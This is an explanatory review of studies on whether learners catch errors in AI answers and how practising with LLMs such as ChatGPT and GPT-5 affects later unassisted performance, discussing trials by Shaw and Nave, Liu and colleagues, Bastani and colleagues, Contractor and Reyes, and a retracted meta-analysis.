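Researchers measured influence by comparing the wording of a student's first answer, the AI's text and the student's revision. Suppose the first answer has a similarity of 0.2 to the AI's text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the revision has a similarity of 0.6. If the revision differs from the first answer by 0.5, the measure attributes (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 80% of the change to the AI. The method is useful for essays, which have no single correct answer, but it compares only wording, so a student who adopts the AI's argument in her own words will seem independent.

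### Planting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) did not require people to answer before consulting the AI, but let them consult it whenever they liked, which is closer to how learners use it. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them had a ChatGPT window on the screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

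The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right, and people whose chatbot was wrong got 32%. Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about three in ten. People opened the chat on only about half of the questions, so it must have misled them on roughly six in ten of the questions where they opened it and would have been right without it. This estimate assumes that people who opened the chat were about as good at the questions as those who didn't.

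Shaw and Nave also recorded only participants' answers, not the thinking behind them. Some participants may have considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, which is a failure of judgement but not a surrender. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with access to the chatbot scored about 51%, against 46% for people without it, so consulting it was not a bad policy overall. They were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

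*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) points out that following AI advice is usually rational, so a high rate of acceptance may show only that people delegate sensibly. The researchers therefore made most of the advice wrong and paid people for accuracy. People with access to the advice became less willing to answer "I don't know". That willingness is a useful part of critical thinking, but most experiments don't measure it because they count only right and wrong answers. However, people who did not know that most of the advice was wrong could still reasonably have expected it to be good.

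The experiment closest to everyday study used a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues programmed it to make specific factual errors. An error of this kind would be telling the gym student to treat her before-and-after pulse readings as two unrelated groups. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem by clicking a button under any reply, and they earned a small bonus for doing so. Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology press release *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

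The learners' practice answers suggest that most did not notice the errors, though some may have noticed one and not pressed the button. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. Li, who led the work, explains in the press release that many learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That is reasonable for an expert, but a beginner knows little that a reply could conflict with.

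Students do much better when they know that their job is to find mistakes. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to physics problems and asked whether each was correct. All of the students had studied the relevant physics or were studying it. Two of the solutions contained errors that the model had made repeatedly in earlier trials. The students accepted only 8% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21% of the correct ones.

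In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) asked 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to solve eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help. For each puzzle, the pupils saw ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to use it. Half of the solutions were wrong. The pupils accepted 52% of the wrong solutions and 72% of the correct ones.

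Pupils who rejected a wrong solution from ChatGPT then had to choose an answer from a list without its suggestion. They were right in 22 of 69 cases (32%), about what they would have scored by guessing. Some rejections that looked like checking may therefore have come from distrust, or a wish to try the puzzle themselves, rather than from finding the error.

| Experiment | What people did | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
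|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanations | Answered first, then saw advice | 30% | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Consulted a chatbot if they wished | 93% | 80% |
| Puppart and Aru | Chose whether to use a solution | 72% | 52% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Judged whether a solution was correct | 79% | 8% |

Schemmer and colleagues' figures cover only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, and Shaw and Nave's cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

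In all four experiments the AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than current models are on ordinary coursework. Researchers have little choice, because if the AI made one error in 50 answers, a learner would have to work through 250 questions to see five errors. But a long run of correct answers encourages automation bias, so learners could well accept a larger share of wrong answers in real study than in these experiments, even though they would see fewer of them.

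### Incentives, feedback and warnings

Shaw and Nave tested whether people check more when accuracy matters to them. In their third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong AI advice they consulted, against 20% in the comparison group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. They were therefore more discerning, following correct advice 35 points more often than wrong advice, against 8 points in the comparison group.

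People in the paid group may have become more discerning simply by working harder on the questions. Payment and feedback also raised scores on a question answered without the chatbot, from 42% to 64%, and people who can solve a problem find it easier to reject a wrong solution. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group got 46% right and the comparison group 31%. Relative to each group's score without the chatbot, wrong advice therefore lowered scores by 29% in the paid group and 28% in the comparison group. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also gave payment and feedback together, so it isn't clear from their experiment which of the two helped.

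In a second experiment, time pressure made little difference. People with 30 seconds per question followed wrong advice 72% of the time, and people with no limit followed it 75% of the time.

Puppart and Aru tried a warning instead. Half the pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a short general introduction. The pupils who read the full text accepted 49% of wrong solutions, against 56% in the other group, but with so few pupils the true effect could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The full-text group also rejected 37% of correct solutions, against 19%, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT in general but no better at finding its errors.

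Their decision times fit the same interpretation. Pupils who took longer to judge wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but pupils who took longer to judge correct solutions rejected more of them (0.35). Researchers who use time as a sign of careful checking may be measuring hesitation instead.

In a maths tutoring experiment reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), learners rated an LLM's feedback as less useful when it contained more errors, but their learning gains did not show the same decline. Learners can therefore notice that a tool is unreliable without being measurably harmed by its errors, so their ratings of the tool are not a reliable way to detect such harm.

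### Checking at work

Adults also learn with AI at work, where mistakes can have more serious consequences than a lower mark. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, to describe tasks for which they had used generative AI. The workers gave 936 examples and said, for each one, whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made mental activities such as analysing and evaluating take more or less effort.

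Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking on it, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Most said that AI reduced the effort of thinking. They also described shifting their effort from gathering material and writing drafts to verifying facts, fitting the output to their needs and overseeing the task. People checked to protect the quality of their work or to avoid harmful mistakes. Those who did not check gave reasons such as lacking time, believing that checking was outside their job, and not knowing enough about the subject to improve the AI's answer.

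People are probably most confident in AI on routine tasks, where it is usually right and there is less to think about. The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may therefore not be an effect of AI, although trade magazines tended to report it as one, as in THE Journal's headline *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and for differences between workers, which helps, but they surveyed each person only once. All the workers used AI at least once a week, so the survey has no information about people who rarely use it.

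The apparent shift towards verification may have another source. Before the survey began, Lee and colleagues explained critical thinking with examples, including checking the tone of an AI-written email and verifying that code is accurate. They did this so that participants would recognise critical thinking in their own work, but it may also have led them to think of critical thinking mainly as checking AI output.

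Lee and colleagues distinguish over-reliance from accepting a correct answer that is merely good enough. They point out that a worker who uses an AI's text unedited may have read it closely and decided it needed no changes.

### Checking in real conversations

Chat logs record what people actually type, usually without an experimenter's instructions, while surveys rely on what people report. But the logs don't show what people think or look up elsewhere, which surveys can cover.

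*Do Students Rely on AI?* analysed 315 conversations that 182 students at Johns Hopkins University had with ChatGPT during 30-minute quiz sessions in autumn 2023. The students gave no initial answer, so the researchers could not calculate the two ratios. Instead, they gave each conversation a four-digit code, using 1 for yes and 0 for no, to record whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. For example, 0-0-1-0 means that the student followed a wrong answer that did not address the question, and then got the question wrong.

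The students relied little on ChatGPT overall, and 34 of the 216 assigned to use it never did. Those who used it badly on one problem often used it badly on the next. Many students had hardly used the tool at the time of the study, so the low rate of reliance is weak evidence of how much students rely on it in 2026. The coding scheme is more useful. Its main weakness is that a student who worked through the explanation and one who copied the answer can both receive 1-1-1-1, although only the first has practised.

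The *AI Fluency Index* (2026), a much larger analysis by Claude's maker, Anthropic, counts behaviours such as questioning the AI's reasoning in nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations from January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", a finished product such as a document, code or an interactive tool. According to The Decoder, people in these conversations were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, although they had given more precise instructions at the start.

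Polished output may well discourage checking, as automation bias would predict. But people check a program by running it and a document by reading it, and neither shows up in a chat. How much the differences matter also depends on how common the behaviour is. A drop of 3.7 percentage points would be large if people normally checked facts in 9% of conversations, but small if they did so in 60%.

The index also found that people who refined their requests over several messages questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as people who did not. Longer conversations offer more chances to question it. If a person has a 5% chance of challenging the AI in each message after its first answer, a conversation with one such message has a 5% chance of containing a challenge. With six such messages, the chance of at least one challenge is about 26%, more than five times as high, even though the person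 is no more critical.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

Few studies have asked people about their checking and then tested the same people. In Lau and colleagues' study of 191 adults, people who described themselves as more careful with AI were slightly better at judging a chatbot's statements (a correlation of 0.25). By contrast, Deutsch and Oca's students who were more confident of spotting AI errors were slightly worse at judging the solutions (−0.30), although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Shodunke and Olayemi's students sometimes said that the AI had influenced them when they had changed nothing. These results suggest that learners' descriptions of their own checking predict their behaviour weakly at best.

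The gap between groups is larger. Manikonda and colleagues' students rated themselves near the top of the scale for evaluating AI output, while the statistics learners missed most of a chatbot's errors even though they had a textbook and were offered a bonus. The two groups were different people, so part of the gap may reflect what they knew. Part of it also comes from the question, because students who say they check AI output may be thinking of essays they submit for a grade, where a false reference could get them in trouble, rather than explanations they read while studying.

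### Whether routine use reduces checking

Bainbridge, whom Lee and colleagues cite, described it as an irony of automation that when machines take over routine work, people lose the practice they need to handle the exceptions. If this holds for LLMs, a student who hands over her ordinary exercises to one will gradually become worse at noticing wrong answers.

The evidence that regular users check less is mixed. In Deutsch and Oca's study, students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). With 38 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.61. The accuracy score also counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, and 16 of the students' 22 mistakes were of the second kind. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious of the AI rather than too trusting.

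Li and colleagues found that people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report the statistics chatbot's errors. This might be because experience teaches people where chatbots go wrong, or because people who are good at spotting errors enjoy using chatbots more. Trust predicts checking more consistently than experience does. Learners who trusted the statistics chatbot more reported fewer of its errors, and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often.

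None of these studies followed the same learners' checking over months, so they can show only that less checking sometimes goes with more use or more trust. To test whether checking declines, researchers could randomly assign students to do their coursework with or without an LLM for a semester, and plant errors in an AI's answers at the start and the end. Among Puppart and Aru's pupils, acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. With that much variation, a simple comparison at the end would need about 135 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

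The planted errors would have to be equally frequent and equally hard to spot both times. Otherwise students might check less at the end because the AI had improved. If a tool's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a student who checks 100 answers finds two mistakes instead of 20, so checking less often may be sensible.

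## Testing reasoning after the AI is taken away

Planted errors show whether learners accept wrong answers, but not what they lose when the AI is right and does the work for them. To find out, researchers let people practise with an AI, then test them without it. In some of these experiments, people who had practised with an LLM did worse than people who had practised alone, and in others they did better. Much seems to depend on whether the LLM did what the test measured.

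### How the experiments work

Suppose 200 students are learning to choose between statistical tests. A researcher randomly assigns each student to one of two groups. Both groups do the same twelve exercises, but only one may use an LLM. Then everyone takes the same exam, with new data sets and no LLM. Because assignment is random, the groups should start out roughly equal in ability, workload and liking for effort, and in traits nobody thought to measure. Surveys and panels can't guarantee that. If the exam scores differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be something that happened after the groups were formed.

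Scores on the practice exercises can't replace the test, because they measure the student and the LLM together. If the LLM solves all twelve exercises, the group using it gets full marks even if nobody reads the questions. Comparing a student's homework with her own exam is no better. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students score much higher on assignments where AI is available than on supervised exams without it, but notes that the two also differ in format, stakes and timing.

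A randomized experiment can also mislead if it has no unassisted test. After their survey, Yuan and colleagues told half of a group of 132 students to hand in ChatGPT's answers to three tasks and the other half to work alone. The ChatGPT group then scored 1.37 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, a very large difference. But the measure was the survey's questionnaire about habits of thought, which are unlikely to change that much in one sitting. The students had probably just described what the experimenters had told them to do.

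Researchers have to compare the groups as they assigned them, whether or not people used the LLM. If only the keenest students in the AI group ignore the LLM, leaving them out would make the group look worse than it is. When some people in the AI group don't use the LLM, the difference between the groups understates its effect on those who do. Dividing that difference by the share of the AI group who used the LLM estimates the effect on users, provided that being offered an LLM doesn't affect the others.

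### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three such trials for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to problems with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" got the answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

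With the AI, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. Without it, they solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% in the control group. To express the gap as Cohen's d, one divides it by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (0.57 − 0.74) / 0.38 ≈ −0.45

The AI group also skipped more of the test problems, 20% against 11%.

The first trial, however, had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who knew nothing about fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest participants from the control group but very few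 from the AI group.

The exclusions could account for most of the gap. If the excluded people would have solved a quarter of the test problems, including them would put the control group at about 61% and the AI group at 56%, reducing the gap from 17 points to 5. If they would have solved none, there would be no gap.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and corrected it in a second trial with 667 people. Everyone first solved three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems and removed it before the test, so that both groups had something taken away.

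In the second trial, the gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group solving 71% of the test problems and the control group 77% (d = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03). On a three-problem test, that is about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. The second trial gives the more trustworthy estimate for fractions, and it is close to the first trial's estimate after a rough correction for the excluded people.

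The third trial used reading comprehension questions from SAT practice material. In each, people read two short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. In one test question, the first text claims that self-healing Roman concrete could lead to longer-lasting bridges, and the second gives reasons for doubt. This is closer to critical thinking than fractions are, since the reader has to work out what an argument depends on. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three without it. On the last three, the AI group answered 76% correctly, against 89% in the control group (d = −0.42), and skipped 8%, against 1%. The trial had only 168 people after exclusions, so the true effect could be anywhere from −0.73 to −0.11.

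Some details of the trials probably made the AI look more harmful than it was. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. In the reading trial, the control group's sidebar had tips on answering the questions, such as eliminating options with one wrong detail, which people could still use after the sidebar was removed. In both fractions trials, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem, so people who had worked it out ten minutes earlier had an advantage over those who had copied the answer, partly because they remembered that particular problem.

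It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from AI itself, because none of the trials had a group with a printed answer key. If people who copied from a key did equally badly on the test, the effect would come from copying, which was already known to hurt learning. LLMs would still matter because they can supply answers to almost any exercise.

### Inability or unwillingness

A lower test score can mean that people couldn't solve the problems or that they didn't try. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty. In each trial, the extra skipping in the AI group was about half as large as its shortfall in correct answers (9 points of 17, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). Skipping would therefore explain about half the gap if people could have solved every problem they skipped. They would have solved only some of them, so it probably explains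 less than half. People who did answer may also have tried less hard. If paying for correct answers on the test closed the gap, that would show that the AI group had been able to solve the problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. An AI that answers in seconds may change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder. People who let the AI do the work also get no chance to find out what they can do alone. A third possibility is that people were annoyed to lose a helpful tool without warning. The control group in the second trial also lost a sidebar, but it only showed solutions they had already seen.

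### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Of the 308, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it.

| How people in the second trial worked | Number | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
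| Asked the AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned, so the kind of help they asked for may not have caused the difference. A person who wants to finish quickly, for example, may ask for answers while practicing and also give up on the test.

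The people who ignored the AI practised alone, much as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems against the control group's 77%. The AI can't have caused that 12-point lead, because they didn't use it, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with. If self-selection can raise one group's score by 12 points, it could also explain much of the 12-point deficit of those who asked for answers.

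To check whether the groups differed at the start, Liu and colleagues compared scores on the three easy problems and found no significant difference. But someone who is careless with harder fractions can still solve 1/2 ÷ 1/4, so these problems couldn't reveal much about differences in skill. Dividing the 6-point gap between the groups as assigned by the 88% who used the AI gives a fairer estimate of its effect on those users, about 7 points.

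The best way to compare answers with hints is to assign learners to tools that give one or the other. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The study took place in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade maths classes in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

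One group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solution. Both tools ran on GPT-4. During practice, the GPT Base group did 48% better than the pupils without AI, and the GPT Tutor group did 127% better. On an exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the pupils who had practised without it. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as those pupils, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

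The GPT Tutor result is the clearest evidence that scores earned with an AI are a poor measure of learning. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The trial also supports giving hints, since GPT Tutor, which withheld solutions, avoided most of the harm. But GPT Tutor also had better material from teachers to draw on than GPT Base did, and the trial can't separate the effect of that material from the effect of withholding answers.

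The 17% loss is a percentage of the control group's average mark, which makes it sound larger than it is. In standard deviations, the loss was 0.19, which is conventionally small and almost the same as in the second fractions trial. The two figures are consistent only if the exam marks varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 90% of the average. A loss of 0.19 standard deviations would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

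### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution, and everyone could search the web. All of them then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio and could read code and find mistakes in it.

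The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (d = 0.74). Anthropic, which supported the research, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The sample was small, so the true value of d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

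The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding mistakes. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio. This fits the idea of desirable difficulties, since the errors slowed people down but also taught them something. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, but the group without AI still scored higher on the quiz.

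Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Four people had the assistant write everything and averaged 39%. Another four asked a question or two on the first task, then had the assistant do the second, and averaged 35%. The four who kept asking the assistant to check or repair their code were the slowest and averaged 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%. The other five asked for explanations along with code, or asked follow-up questions about code they had received, and also scored well.

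These groups are tiny, and the comparison has the same weakness as the one between answers and hints. Together, the twelve people with the better habits averaged about 69%, only slightly more than the group without AI. But they were the more successful half of the AI users, and the top half of any group would be expected to beat a comparable group's average by a wide margin. Asking good questions may have protected these people, or they may have been strong programmers who would have done better still without the assistant.

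People in online studies may use AI even when they are assigned to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people complied. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI. If some people in their control group had ChatGPT open from the beginning, those people could easily have used it on the test too, while people in the AI group had to open a new window. That would exaggerate the harm from using AI. Requiring answers as fractions may have discouraged people from using calculators, but LLMs can easily give answers as fractions.

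Small trials can overstate effects. In another pilot, with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations in quiz scores, more than twice the gap in their main experiment. They had expected this and planned the main experiment for an effect half as large as the pilot's.

### Essays and decisions

A finished essay doesn't show who did the thinking. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 117 university students revised an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing tools or nothing extra. Metacognitive laziness means letting the AI take over the planning and checking of one's own work. The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had learned about the subject or how well they could apply it elsewhere. The trial therefore found no evidence that using ChatGPT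 either increased or reduced students' knowledge.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, against 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

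The experiment doesn't support the claim, made in many news reports, that ChatGPT damages the brain. People who compose a text themselves use their brains differently from people who ask for one, and an EEG recorded during the task can't show a lasting change. The memory result is more persuasive but unsurprising, because people remember what they wrote better than what they pasted. To look for an after-effect, the team had people switch conditions in a fourth session, but only 18 came back for it. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results, and ask for a more cautious interpretation. Liu and colleagues also list the study among those with small samples.

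Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured critical thinking more directly. They gave 393 people a set of documents about a civic decision, some relevant and trustworthy and some not. Each person had to decide what to do and justify the decision in an essay. Markers score such essays mainly on how many good arguments the writer uses from the documents. Unlike in the Watson–Glaser test, people aren't told where to look for a flaw.

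Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to have either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay, and to have an LLM for the first third of that time, all of it, the last third or none of it. With 10 minutes, those who had the LLM from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, those who started without it wrote better essays, whether or not they got it later, and those who had it from the start also remembered less of the documents.

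Extra time greatly improved the essays and recall of people who began alone but hardly helped people who began with the LLM, which helps explain the reversal. Perhaps an early summary made them feel they already knew what the documents said, so they had little reason to read them. People rated their own critical thinking about the same in each condition, so a questionnaire would have missed these differences.

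The essay scores do not come from an unassisted test, since some people still had the LLM while they wrote. The recall results come closer to one. Each of the eight conditions had only about 50 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone designs a course around it. It agrees with work by Kumar and colleagues, which Zhi and colleagues cite. In that work, people practising maths problems learned most from an LLM's explanation if they had tried the problem first.

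### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of Liu and colleagues with ordinary ChatGPT and no guardrails. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool and had a logged-in ChatGPT account open on their screens. The other half could use the web but no AI. Proctors watched both groups. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without notes, the web or AI.

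Students without AI access answered 56% of the questions correctly, and access raised scores by 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations). Access led about 67% of the students to use the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those students was about 10 points (6.7/0.67). A week later, the AI group still scored higher on a new test.

Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, for example by looking things up. Rule-breakers scored 17.4 points higher than others, so cheating could explain 0.126 × 17.4 ≈ 2.2 points of the 6.7-point lead. The remaining 4.5 points would no longer be statistically significant. But students with AI access also led on the later test, so cheating is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

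Contractor and Reyes also used an LLM to sort the AI users by their ChatGPT logs. About half had mainly used ChatGPT to understand the topic, and a third had mainly had it do their writing. On the immediate test, the first group scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than students without AI, and the second group scored 0.33 higher. These groups are self-selected, as in the fractions trial, but even students who had ChatGPT draft their essays learned more facts than students who wrote their own.

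Other trials of AI tutors also found gains. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people practising algebra or statistics hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Only those with ChatGPT's hints improved significantly more than those with none. The gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT's were better. The hints were fixed, and learners couldn't ask the chatbot for more. Contractor and Reyes cite trials in which pupils practised with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance and gained 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations on tests, and one in which an AI tutor built on the course textbook raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations.

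GPT Tutor neither helped nor harmed pupils on the exam, and other experiments have also found no overall effect of LLM access on learning.

| Experiment | People | Help during practice | Unassisted score compared with no AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | 305 | GPT-5, answers on request | −0.45 (distorted by exclusions) |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | 585 | GPT-5, answers on request | −0.20 |
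| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | GPT-5, answers on request | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | GPT-4, like ordinary ChatGPT | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | As above | GPT-4, hints only | About 0 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | GPT-4o, full code on request | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Any AI tool | +0.27 |

### Why the results differ

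People who used GPT-5, the newest of these models, still did worse afterwards even though it had the correct solution to every fraction problem, so the quality of the model doesn't explain the pattern.

A better explanation is which part of the work the AI replaced. In the fractions trials, the test required people to calculate, which the AI had done for them. In the Middlebury trial, the AI mostly replaced drafting, and the test covered facts and concepts. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, so they had more contact with the tested material. On this account, an LLM harms the skill it replaces and may help with others. A statistics student who has an LLM draft her report could still learn to choose statistical tests, provided she chooses them herself.

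The studies also gave participants different incentives. The Middlebury students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told the programmers to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues paid the same for right and wrong answers and took the AI away without warning. People who don't expect a test have little reason to do more than finish the tasks. Some homework is like this, though most students know an exam will follow.

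The Middlebury result also depends on both groups working for the same time, about 33 minutes, in a room where there was little else to do. Contractor and Reyes point out that students working at home may use AI to finish sooner, and that learning more per minute doesn't help someone who studies for half as long. They cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework marks and lowered exam results, mainly for students with high homework marks and suspiciously short working times.

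The benefits may also be uneven. At Middlebury, students in the lowest quarter by grades or admission-test scores gained only about 0.05 standard deviations, while those in the upper half gained several times as much. Each group has only about 50 students, so the difference is uncertain.

### What the meta-analyses pool

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect, usually in standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18. This is larger than the median of 0.10 in a collection of 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, and smaller than the 0.29 for human tutoring. But the estimates range from clear losses to clear gains, so the average doesn't predict what any one tool will do. The average also depends on which tools researchers test, rising with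 more trials of carefully designed tutors and falling with more trials of unrestricted chatbots.

The most influential meta-analysis, published by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, gave a far higher figure. It combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations. That is three times the effect of human tutoring and would move an average student to about the 81st percentile. Wang and Fan recommended using ChatGPT widely at all levels of schooling. Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), and it spread widely on social media.

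The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026 (Wang and Fan, *Retraction Note*, 2026), citing "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" (quoted in University of Edinburgh, *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*, 2026). *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, a critique by other researchers, alleges numerous errors in how Wang and Fan took data from the original studies. Williamson, who studies education technology at Edinburgh, also thinks that a meta-analysis two and a half years after ChatGPT's release was premature. Any claim that rests on the figure of 0.867 should now be dropped, but the retraction is not evidence that ChatGPT harms learning.

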